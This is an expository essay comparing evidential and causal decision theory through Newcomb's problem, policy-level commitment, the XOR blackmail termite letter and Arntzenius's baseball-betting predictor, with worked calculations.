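# Evidential decision theory with advance commitment: blackmail, copies and naturalized induction

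## Evidential choice and the standpoint before the evidence

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one of its two best-known rules, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, given all her evidence. Utility is a number for how much she values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable she thinks each outcome is. Ahmed puts the rule in everyday words in *Evidential Decision Theory*: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

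Under the main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely indicates. The two rules agree most of the time. Studying for an exam, for example, is evidence of a good result because it helps produce one. The rules disagree when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause, and philosophers have argued about such cases for over fifty years. Part of the argument is about timing, because an agent who evaluates an act after her evidence has come in sometimes gets a different answer than if she evaluates a whole plan from the standpoint she had before it arrived.

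### The two formulas

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes expected utility as a sum over possible worlds, where a world is one complete way things might go, and leaves a gap in the formula for the probability. Ordinary conditional probability in that gap gives EDT:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | a, e) · u(w)

The letter a stands for the act and e for the agent's total evidence. P(w | a, e) is her confidence that w is the actual world, given that evidence and given that she does a, and u(w) is the utility of w. CDT has the same sum with a different probability:

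U(a) = Σ_w P(w ∥ a, e) · u(w)

The double bar marks a subjunctive supposition: how likely would w be if she were to do a, with everything outside her influence left as it is? One way to make this exact, called imaging, is to move the probability of each world where she does something else onto the most similar worlds where she does a. David Lewis proposed another in 1981, and it is easier to calculate with. List the rival hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend causally on her act, and weight each by her present confidence in it:

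U(a) = Σ_K P(K | e) · u(K and a)

The act does not appear in P(K | e), so any evidence the act provides about K does not affect the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the various causal formulas give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all this, and knows that the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way she chooses.

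| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she values only money, and values each dollar equally. The evidential calculation is then:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box. For the causal calculation, let q be her confidence, before she considers what her own choice indicates, that the opaque box is full. Her act cannot change what is in the box, so the same q goes into both lines:

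- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every value of q, so CDT favours it even when the predictor is 100 per cent accurate. EDT favours one-boxing as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the two-boxers' reply with airline passengers. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. On this view, one-boxers had better options than two-boxers but failed to choose the best one. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw there.

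Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), leaving out causal notions for economy. Terry Horgan argued for one-boxing in 1981. Huw Price defended EDT in 1986, but by 2012 he was proposing a blend of evidential and causal ideas. Ahmed defends EDT without adding causal ideas, and thinks a person's decision-making is no less subject to outside influence than her digestion. Lewis objected that EDT commends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Brian Skyrms built a causal theory that averages over the factors an agent cannot influence, and James Joyce worked out the foundations of CDT in a 1999 book.

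### Policies and their ex ante value

So far the agent has been choosing an act. She might instead choose a policy, a plan that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to everything she might observe. The value of a policy ex ante, meaning from before the relevant evidence arrives, is the expected utility conditional on having that policy:

V₀(π) = Σ_w P₀(w | π) · u(w)

Here π denotes the policy and P₀ the agent's probabilities before the evidence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante perspective as the question of what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have wanted to commit to one-boxing. For a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, they calculate an expected value of $750,000 for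 one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. EDT applied to the act gives the same figures, because between the earlier standpoint and the choice the agent observes nothing that bears on what is in the box.

Now let her observe something. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, discusses a variant in which both boxes are transparent. To make it definite, suppose the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the million, fills the box if the forecast is that she would leave the $1,000 behind, and is again right 99 per cent of the time. Compare two policies from before she looks:

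- Leave the $1,000 if the million is there, otherwise take both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both whatever she sees: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The better policy is clearly to leave the $1,000. But suppose she looks, and the million is there. Given that evidence, leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000 and taking everything is worth $1,001,000. There is no further good news for her restraint to carry, since she can already see the money. Ordinary EDT now agrees with CDT that she should take both. (Schwarz found that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class would leave the $1,000 even here, so whatever moved them, it was not EDT.)

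One can see where the gap comes from by splitting a policy's value according to what the agent observes:

V₀(π) = Σ_e P₀(e | π) · V(π | e)

V(π | e) is the utility she should expect under the policy once e has arrived, and P₀(e | π) is the probability that e arrives. If the observation is a weather forecast and the choice is whether to carry an umbrella, her policy about umbrellas is no evidence of what the forecast will be, so the weights P₀(e | π) are the same for every policy. If her response to one forecast also has no bearing on how things go after another, she gets the best policy by picking the best act for each forecast. With the transparent boxes, the weights depend on the policy. She sees the million with probability 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other, and this accounts for nearly all of the $979,010 difference between them. After she has looked, the calculation no longer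 includes the probability of seeing what she saw, so the only difference left between her options is the extra $1,000.

Policy EDT, also called updateless EDT, applies EDT to whole policies from the ex ante standpoint. It matters that policies are valued evidentially because, as Cooper and colleagues note, on a causal reading the best policy depends on which earlier moment one chooses as the standpoint and on how the predictor works. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing from any standpoint after her birth, because her commitments can no longer affect the forecast.

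### Binding, self-change and acting as if bound

The claim that an agent should "commit in advance" can mean any of three things, and the arguments for some are stronger than for others.

Binding means fixing one's later act in advance, by contract, device or a change to oneself. Meacham separates two ways of understanding it. An agent might have an extra act available now that leads straight to the outcome some plan would have produced, or she might have no extra act, just enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower does not help an agent who always follows EDT, since by definition she cannot carry out a plan that departs from EDT at some step. The extra act does help, because in Schwarz's description it turns her later self into an automaton that executes the plan and has nothing left to decide. An evidential agent who knew the transparent boxes were coming, and could bind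 herself in a way the predictor would take into account, should pay up to $979,010 to do so. A causal agent should too, provided the predictor has not yet made the forecast, and hardly anyone disputes either conclusion.

People do dispute whether it excuses a theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that when rational agents do badly only because they cannot bind themselves, the fault is in their situation and not in their decision theory. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it. Evidentialists should hesitate to rely on it in any case, because it also excuses CDT. A causal agent who could bind herself before Newcomb's predictor acted would also end up rich.

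Changing oneself into a different kind of chooser is more sweeping, because the agent replaces the rule by which she will make all her later choices, including those in situations she has never thought about. The new rule she adopts depends on the one she starts from. A commenter on the essay *Can you control the past* observes that a causal agent who rewrites herself goes on neglecting correlations older than the rewrite. Her successor takes one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite, and both boxes if it examined her before. An evidential agent takes correlations into account regardless of when they arose. She is limited instead by what she already knows, because she uses that knowledge to assess the new rule.

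Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, holds that EDT supports immediately becoming someone who follows policies in this way. Schwarz is less sure that such changes are beneficial when one doesn't know which problems lie ahead. He imagines "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who *would have* two-boxed in the original problem. Everyone sensible takes both boxes in the new problem, but the committed one-boxer finds $1,000 and the committed two-boxer $1,001,000. One reader replied that many people in ordinary life reward trustworthy characters, and that vengeful demons are rare. That seems right as a guess about the world, but it makes the case for any particular self-change depend on what the world is like.

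An agent needs no commitment device or earlier moment of choice to act as she would have wished to be bound to act. Suppose she has never heard of transparent boxes. She walks in, sees the million, works out that leaving the $1,000 belongs to the policy with the highest ex ante value, and leaves it for that reason, as policy EDT requires. Schwarz places Meacham's "cohesive expected utility theory" and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's "functional decision theory" in the same broad family, whose common idea is to choose as agents who do well are disposed to choose.

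It is also by far the most contentious of the three. She is turning down a visible $1,000, and nothing she does now will alter what the predictor did. Schwarz thinks a rational agent might *end up* one-boxing because she bound herself earlier, but could not rationally decide to one-box. Causal theorists can similarly say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. So the uncontroversial case for binding shows only that a binding device would have been worth having. Establishing policy EDT takes a further argument that an agent who had no such device should act as though she had.

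### Two charges against EDT

Critics say that an evidential agent will pay to control what news she receives. Skyrms gave an early example in 1982. Suppose that, in the earlier case with the opaque box and the 99 per cent predictor, a demon threatens to reveal the contents before she chooses unless she pays $100,000. If she refuses, she will see what is in the box and take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor has very probably foreseen that, so refusing is worth about $11,000. If she pays, she stays ignorant and one-boxes, which is worth $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. So she pays a large sum to avoid learning something useful. Had she bound herself to take only the opaque box regardless of what anyone showed her, she could have ignored the demon and still expected $990,000. Critics make the same charge using the letter case, also known as XOR blackmail, which many people find more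 damaging. In that case, a predictor's letter arrives only if either a disaster has happened or the reader would pay, but not both.

Critics also ask how the agent can work out P(w | a, e). She is a physical part of the world she is reasoning about, so to use her evidence she has to know which physical processes, in each world she considers possible, count as her having that evidence. This is the problem of naturalized induction, and a rule that answers it is called a bridge. Oesterheld suspects there may be no objective fact about which bridge is correct, and he raises the same problem for CDT as for EDT.

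## The blackmail letter and why evidential reasoning pays

The letter case comes from a paper about how AI systems should make decisions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls it "evidential blackmail". An AI system that trades shares has money in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The system sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the system $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the system's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. After finding out whether there is a scandal, the researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this procedure without revealing which of the two is true.

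Suppose the message has arrived and the system follows EDT. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Losing $100 million is the better news, so it pays. Soares and Fallenstein object that paying has no influence on whether there is a scandal. A system that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so on their figures it should expect, before any message arrives, to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse should expect to lose 0.004 × $150 million, which is $600,000.

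Later papers tell a more domestic story. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the name XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version of the Damascus paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter, and sends it if exactly one of these holds: she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. She reads all this in the letter. If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities:

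| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Someone who would pay does no better than someone who would refuse if she has termites, and $1,000 worse if she doesn't. But once the letter has come, EDT compares only the two cells of the table that are still possible, in which the payer loses $1,000 and the refuser loses $1,000,000.

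In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people don't normally use it for a case like this. In his wording of the letter, the predictor even mentions not having put the termites there. An ordinary blackmailer threatens a harm that payment would prevent, whereas paying the predictor won't get rid of any termites. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case of ordinary blackmail, in which the researcher releases a computer virus that will crash the market unless the trading system pays within a day. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out, because payment stops it.

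### A worked example

The papers don't specify the probability of termites, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity. The figures below are therefore illustrative, except for the $1,000,000 and the $1,000. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent and the forecast is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the homeowner is going to do and whether or not she has termites.

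Now take 100,000 homeowners who would pay on getting the letter, and another 100,000 who would refuse. Each group has 1,000 infested houses. Among the payers, 99,000 have no termites, and they get the letter when the forecast is right, which makes 98,010. The 1,000 payers with termites get it only when the forecast is wrong, which makes 10. Among the refusers, 990 of the 1,000 with termites get it because the forecast is right, and 990 of the 99,000 without termites get it because the forecast is wrong. (A fallible predictor sends some false letters. Those ten payers with termites, for example, read that exactly one of two things is true when neither is.)

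| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Letters to houses with termites | 10 | 990 |
| Letters to houses without termites | 98,010 | 990 |
| Chance of termites, given the letter | 0.01% | 50% |
| Average loss, given the letter | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| Average loss over the whole group | $10,980.20 | $10,000 |

An evidential agent who has received the letter calculates the expected loss of each act using the probability of termites given the letter and that act. Paying has an expected loss of $1,000 + 0.000102 × $1,000,000, or about $1,102. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, so she pays.

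Before any letter arrives, EDT ranks the policy of refusing above the policy of paying. Both policies carry the same 1 per cent chance of termites, and so the same $10,000 of expected damage. But the payer also hands over $1,000 whenever the letter comes, which has a probability of 0.9802 under her policy, so she expects to lose another $980.20. Because this ranking reverses once the letter arrives, it matters a great deal whether she could have committed to refusing beforehand.

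The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. Write r for the accuracy. By the same reasoning as in the table:

P(termites | letter, refuse) = 0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99(1 − r))

P(termites | letter, pay) = 0.01(1 − r) / (0.01(1 − r) + 0.99r)

An evidential agent pays if the difference between these two chances of termites, multiplied by $1,000,000, is more than $1,000. This happens when the accuracy is above about 51.3 per cent. At that accuracy, the chance of termites is about 1.05 per cent if she refuses and 0.95 per cent if she pays, and the difference of 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1,000. In an exchange with an anonymous reader that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017, Soares guessed that even 51 per cent would probably be enough if the termites were costly enough compared with the demand. At 51 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of termites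 and a demand of $1,000, they would have to cost about $1.26 million.

### Why a causal agent refuses

A causal agent also learns from the letter. If she knows that she is the kind of agent who refuses, she should think it 50 per cent likely that she has termites. But, as in Newcomb's problem, she uses the same probability for both of her options, so she calculates that refusing is $1,000 better however likely she thinks termites are.

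Judea Pearl's causal graphs show why the probability stays the same. One draws an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. To evaluate an act, one sets the act by hand, deletes the arrows that lead into it, and lets the change spread only along the arrows that lead out. Abram Demski (2017), in *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, had trouble drawing such a graph for the letter case. The letter seemed to be both a cause of the act, since she pays only if she gets it, and an effect of the act, since the predictor sends it according to what she will do. He solved this by adding a copy of the act. His graph has five variables:

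- D, the disaster. No arrows lead into it.
- A′, the abstract fact of what the agent does if she sees the letter. No arrows lead into it either.
- L, the letter. It has arrows from A′ and D, and arrives when exactly one of the two is true.
- A, the actual payment. It has arrows from A′ and L. If the letter arrives, A matches A′, and otherwise she pays nothing.
- U, her utility, with arrows from A and D.

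When the causal agent considers paying, she intervenes on A, which cuts it off from A′ and L. The only arrow out of A leads to U, so paying changes how much money she has but not the letter or the disaster. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, thought the copy was unnecessary because CDT can let the predictor respond to an earlier state of the agent. Demski agreed that the graph has the same structure either way. The manuscript of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a variable for the agent's predisposition in much the same place.

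This reasoning is odd even for people who like its conclusion, because it implies that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a causal agent with termites what would have happened if he had paid. He answers that he would still have had the letter and the termites and would have been $1,000 poorer. On their own functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. She answers that if she were someone who paid, the letter would not have come. She refuses because being a payer would change when she gets letters but not whether she has termites.

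### Self-knowledge and experiments

Evidentialists have a standard way of dealing with cases like this. In the best-known case, the smoking lesion, we imagine that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Ellery Eells replied in 1984 with the tickle defence. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice how strong her desire is. Once she has taken that desire into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits it.

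Soares and Levinstein chose the letter case over the smoking lesion partly because this defence doesn't work on it, and partly because the homeowner, unlike the smoker, need not be unsure of her own desires. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2017), also makes the point that the modifications that get EDT to smoke do not stop it paying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their evidential agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. They also consider ratification, Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only acts that still look best when she supposes she has decided on them. If she has decided to pay, refusing would be a slip, but an infallible predictor foresees slips as well, so refusing would still mean that she has termites, and paying still looks best. They see only one way to keep her from paying, which is to make her certain that she won't, and that raises the separate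 problem of acts with probability zero.

This matters to Demski because he had hoped to show that EDT and CDT agree for any agent who knows herself well. His idea was a version of the tickle defence. An agent who knows how she typically behaves can try things out at random and see which of her acts really make a difference. He thought that if the two theories still disagreed, something in the problem had to be preventing her from experimenting, which seemed unfair and a reason to set the problem aside. With a perfect predictor, the letter case does prevent her from experimenting properly, but it doesn't seem unfair to him.

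A worked example shows the difficulty. Suppose an evidential agent normally pays, but a random device in her head makes her refuse one time in a hundred, and a predictor foresees what the device will do. She faces 100,000 separate rumours, each with a 1 per cent chance of termites. In the 99,000 cases where she is set to pay, she gets letters only in the 98,010 without termites. In the 1,000 where she is set to refuse, she gets letters only in the 10 with termites, so she finds termites every time she refuses. In the other 990 there were no termites, but no letter came, so she never got to refuse. Although her experiment was properly random, she still learns from it that refusing goes with termites. This is a pattern statisticians know well, in which two unrelated things become related when one looks only at cases selected by an effect of both.

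But the predictor has to foresee the device. Suppose the predictor knows that she normally pays but can't tell when the device will fire. The letter then comes only when there are no termites, so she never has termites when she randomly refuses. An evidential agent with that record would refuse and keep her $1,000. If she then became someone who normally refuses, the letter would come only when there were termites, whatever the device did, and she would still have no reason to pay. So the claim that self-knowledge is useless here is right for an infallible predictor, and for a fallible one whose accuracy is the same whichever act she performs, as in the worked example, but wrong for a predictor who only reads her character. The letter case is a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, but it requires a stranger kind of predictor than the story about a greedy letter-writer suggests.

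### Are the payers really the ones without termites?

An evidentialist can accept every number in the table and still pay. She has a letter, and among people with letters, those who pay lose $1,102 on average and those who refuse lose $500,000. She can argue that an average that includes people who never got a letter is irrelevant to her decision.

The anonymous reader in the exchange that MIRI published argued similarly that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best for someone who knows she has the letter. The reader also suggested that by paying she can change whether she has termites. This is a mistake if it means that paying would lower the number of infested houses, because there are 1,000 infested houses in each group. But the evidentialist doesn't need this claim, because she only has to say that paying is the act she would be most glad to learn of.

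Critics can object that the two groups of letter-holders differ because of how the predictor selected them. It leaves out nearly all the payers who have termites, 990 people in all, and nearly all the refusers who don't. The payers with letters look fortunate because nearly all the unfortunate payers got no letter.

This explains the statistic but doesn't quite refute the evidentialist. She knows how the predictor selects people and has used that knowledge correctly. Given the letter, 0.01 per cent and 50 per cent are the right conditional probabilities. The headteacher's trick misleads a parent who wants to know which school would teach her child better, because that question is about an effect. The evidentialist denies that she has to ask about effects. So the comparison with schools will persuade people who already think choice is about effects, but they had a reason to refuse to pay without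 it.

Soares answers the reader differently. With an accurate predictor, he says, the agent chooses between two pairs of possible worlds. If she is a payer, the possibilities are a letter without termites and no letter with termites. If she is a refuser, they are a letter with termites and no letter without. The chance of termites is the same in both pairs, so what she would be buying for $1,000 is that the letter shows up only when the house is clean. (The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* slightly overstates the price. Its formula charges the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, although no letter would then come. Soares's version leaves that charge out, and the verdict is the same.)

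He acknowledges that his answer has a drawback, since the agent he describes does not update on the fact that she is holding the letter. Most people would say that an agent should use all her evidence, and the letter is very strong evidence. The causal agent can agree, because she updates on the letter and still refuses. Someone who thinks that all evidence counts, and that an act matters for what it indicates as well as for what it causes, has no reason yet to refuse. Her difficulty is that she agreed with the critics an hour earlier, before the letter arrived.

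### Paying for news

Lewis accused EDT of managing the news and complained that it "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) defend the complaint but think Newcomb's problem illustrates it poorly, since other theories take one box there for reasons unrelated to news. They trace the fault to the probability that EDT gives to things the act cannot influence. In the worked example, EDT counts paying as good news because the probability of termites is 0.01 per cent if the agent pays, down from 50 per cent. The evidential calculation values that drop at about $499,900, although the only effect of paying is to lose $1,000.

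Once the letter has come, an evidential agent would pay any sum up to about $499,900, so a greedy predictor has no reason to ask for as little as $1,000. Before any letter arrives, someone who would pay a demand of $400,000 should expect to lose $402,080, while someone who would refuse should still expect to lose $10,000. Yudkowsky pictures the predictor going round town, checking which evidential homeowners have no termites, and writing to all of those who can afford to pay. The only refusers who may get a letter are those with termites, and for them it is a free warning.

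Whether the homeowner is an ostrich depends on the definition. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed applies the word only to a theory that tells people to tamper directly with their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, and the homeowner opens the letter, understands it and draws the correct conclusions. But even if she is not an ostrich in this sense, the charge that she pays for news still stands. When Skyrms's demon threatened to reveal what was in the box, paying at least kept the agent's later self from a choice she could already see would go badly. No later choice depends on whether the homeowner pays the predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein count the letter case in favour of Lewis's charge, but they prefer their own example, in which the agent pays to rig a signal that she will later see. The only predictor that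 example needs is the agent's own knowledge of how she behaves.

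## Arntzenius's baseball bet and the reply of Ahmed and Price

The homeowner who pays the predictor compares herself only with other people who hold a letter, while her critics take the average over the whole town. Evidentialists have to be careful about dismissing the critics' average, because their own best-known argument against CDT also relies on one. The argument takes its name from a 1981 paper by one of its targets, Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*

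### The argument from riches

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps, which come to this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better.
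4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. A causal theorist can work out the average winnings as easily as anyone else, so she can't say that she didn't foresee ending up poorer.

Lewis accepted that one-boxers end up richer, but held that the chooser never has a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because it is either already there or not. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a two-boxer called Chloe argue that the sign of a rational person is the wealth she creates in the long run, which may differ from the wealth she ends up with. By that measure one-boxers do badly, because their choice only leaves $1,000 behind. Adam Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also denies that the argument from one-boxers' greater wealth settles the dispute, and counts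 Horgan, a one-boxer, among those who agree.

None of this makes CDT agents any richer in Newcomb's problem. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) responds by looking for a problem in which EDT agents foreseeably end up poorer than CDT agents. If there is such a problem, the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem is weak evidence that they are rational.

### A bet on the Yankees

Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox. She is convinced that the Yankees will win 90 per cent of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

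| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

If she knows nothing else, both theories recommend the Yankees:

- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70
- Red Sox: 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70

Arntzenius then adds a perfect predictor, who foresees both her bets and the results. Just before she chooses, the predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her next bet, without mentioning a team.

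Suppose Mary follows EDT. If she hears that she will win her bet, backing the Yankees is worth $1 and backing the Red Sox is worth $2, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, backing the Yankees is worth −$2 and backing the Red Sox is worth −$1, so she still backs the Red Sox. Over 100 games, she loses $1 about 90 times and wins $2 about ten times, for a total loss of about $70. If she had ignored the announcements and always backed the Yankees, she would have gained about $70.

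Whichever announcement she hears, backing the Red Sox is $1 better than backing the Yankees. But winning either bet is worth $3 more than losing it, and someone who always backs the Red Sox hears good news before only 10 per cent of games, compared with 90 per cent for someone who always backs the Yankees. That difference costs the Red Sox backer 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 a game, so even with the $1 advantage she does $1.40 worse overall. Once she has heard the announcement, her calculation no longer includes the chance of hearing it, as happened with the transparent boxes.

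Arntzenius had already used the two bets, without the predictor, to explain why it matters how a decision theory divides up the possibilities. Suppose a bettor divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", and gives each the same probability whichever team he backs. The Red Sox bet then looks $1 better in both cases. His mistake is to ignore that he is much more likely to win if he backs the Yankees. EDT normally avoids this mistake by using probabilities conditional on the act. After the predictor has spoken, though, the probability that Mary wins is the same for both bets, so EDT favours the Red Sox bet even with conditional probabilities.

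He also has a more general complaint. Suppose a friend shares all your beliefs and values and then learns something that he isn't allowed to tell you. He may only advise you how to act. Surely, Arntzenius says, you should take his advice, and you should trust your own better-informed future self in the same way. He concludes that new evidence alone should not produce a change of preference that one can see coming. He calls this principle Weak Desire Reflection, and EDT violates it because conditional probabilities can drift in a foreseeable direction. In general,

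Σ_k P(k) · P(o | a, k) ≠ P(o | a)

where k stands for each thing the agent might learn, a for an act and o for an outcome. Before the announcement, Mary values the Yankees bet at $0.70. If she has no idea which team she will back, each announcement has a probability of one half, so she expects her later valuation of the same bet to average 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$2) = −$0.50. For the Red Sox bet, the corresponding figures are −$0.70 now and +$0.50 later.

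### How a causal agent makes 70 cents

A bet does not influence who wins the game, so a causal agent uses the same probability of a Yankees victory for both bets. Arntzenius keeps it at 0.9 even after the announcement, so the causal agent backs the Yankees every time and makes an average of 70 cents a game. A footnote adds the assumption that this agent does not know that he follows CDT and has no opinion about which bet he will place.

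CDT needs this assumption because a bettor who knows which team she will back can work out the winner from the announcement. Let b be her confidence, before the predictor speaks, that she will back the Yankees, and suppose that she thinks her choice of team is independent of the result. Then:

P(Yankees win | "you will win") = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

P(Yankees win | "you will lose") = 0.9(1 − b) / (0.9(1 − b) + 0.1b)

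When b is one half, both probabilities are exactly 0.9, which is Arntzenius's figure. A causal agent backs the Yankees if the probability that they win is above two thirds. Both probabilities are above two thirds when b is between 2/11 and 9/11, or roughly 18 and 82 per cent.

Suppose she is nearly certain that she will back the Yankees, and hears that she will lose. She should infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should switch. But once she is confident that she will back the Red Sox, the same announcement implies that the Yankees will win, and under CDT she should switch back. Decision theorists know this kind of instability from Death in Damascus, a case in which a traveller must choose between two cities and Death is waiting in the one the traveller was reliably predicted to choose. Chris Leong reports in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* that the philosopher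 Joe Carlsmith raised this instability as a reason to distrust the baseball example.

Arntzenius has shown that a causal agent who doesn't know her own habits makes money on these games, but it is less clear what one who does know them would do. This weakens the comparison between the two theories, but Mary still loses 70 cents a game, while anyone who ignores the predictor and backs the Yankees makes 70 cents. Always backing the Yankees is the best policy ex ante, whatever one thinks of CDT.

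### Could there be such a predictor?

Ahmed and Price raise two objections to the example. One is that it is subtly incoherent, in a way that makes it ineffective against EDT. Here they rely on Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964), which discusses when someone could coherently believe that he can affect the past. Dummett imagined a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will have been brave on a hunt that is already over. The chief believes that his dancing reliably goes with their bravery and that he can dance or not as he likes. Dummett argued that the chief can hold both beliefs only if he gives up a third, that he could find out how the hunt went independently of whether he intends to dance. If he could learn that the men had been cowards and then dance anyway, his dancing would not reliably go with bravery.

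One way to apply these conditions to the bet is to suppose that Mary hears she will win and believes three things: the predictor is never wrong, she can back either team, and someone could find out who will win independently of how she means to bet. Then a friend with that information could tell her that the Yankees will win, and she could back the Red Sox and make the predictor wrong. To keep the first two beliefs, she has to give up the third and treat the result as correlated with her bet. In that case, backing the Red Sox is a good way to make $2.

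A commenter on Leong's essay makes the same point by replacing the predictor with someone who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins her bet, or so that she loses it, whichever team she backs. She should then back the Red Sox, and CDT also recommends this. EDT in effect treats a true forecast like the fixer's promise. The commenter thinks the original story contradicts itself, because if Mary can bet as she likes, the predictor can't always be right while the Yankees keep winning 90 per cent of their games.

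We can check this by listing everything Mary might plan to do and asking which announcement would turn out to be true in each case.

| Mary's plan | If the Yankees are going to win | If the Red Sox are going to win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees whatever she hears | Only "you will win" | Only "you will lose" |
| Back the Red Sox whatever she hears | Only "you will lose" | Only "you will win" |
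| Yankees after good news, Red Sox after bad | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox after good news, Yankees after bad | Neither | Either |

If a bettor always backs the same team, the predictor can make a true announcement before every game, and the Yankees can still win 90 per cent of the time. The problem arises only for bettors who let the announcement decide which team they back. Leong describes one who would back the Red Sox after good news and the Yankees after bad. If the Yankees are going to win, the predictor must keep quiet or be wrong. But an evidential Mary always backs the Red Sox, so the story is consistent in her case.

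Arntzenius's example also works with an imperfect predictor. Suppose the announcement is true 99 per cent of the time, whichever team she backs and whichever team wins. After good news, EDT values the Yankees bet at about $1.00 and the Red Sox bet at $1.75. After bad news, the values are −$1.75 and about −$1.00. She still always backs the Red Sox and still loses an average of 70 cents. EDT favours the Red Sox after both announcements as long as the accuracy is above about 94.6 per cent. A fallible predictor also removes the formal contradiction, because a bettor who defied the announcements would just make the predictor wrong more often.

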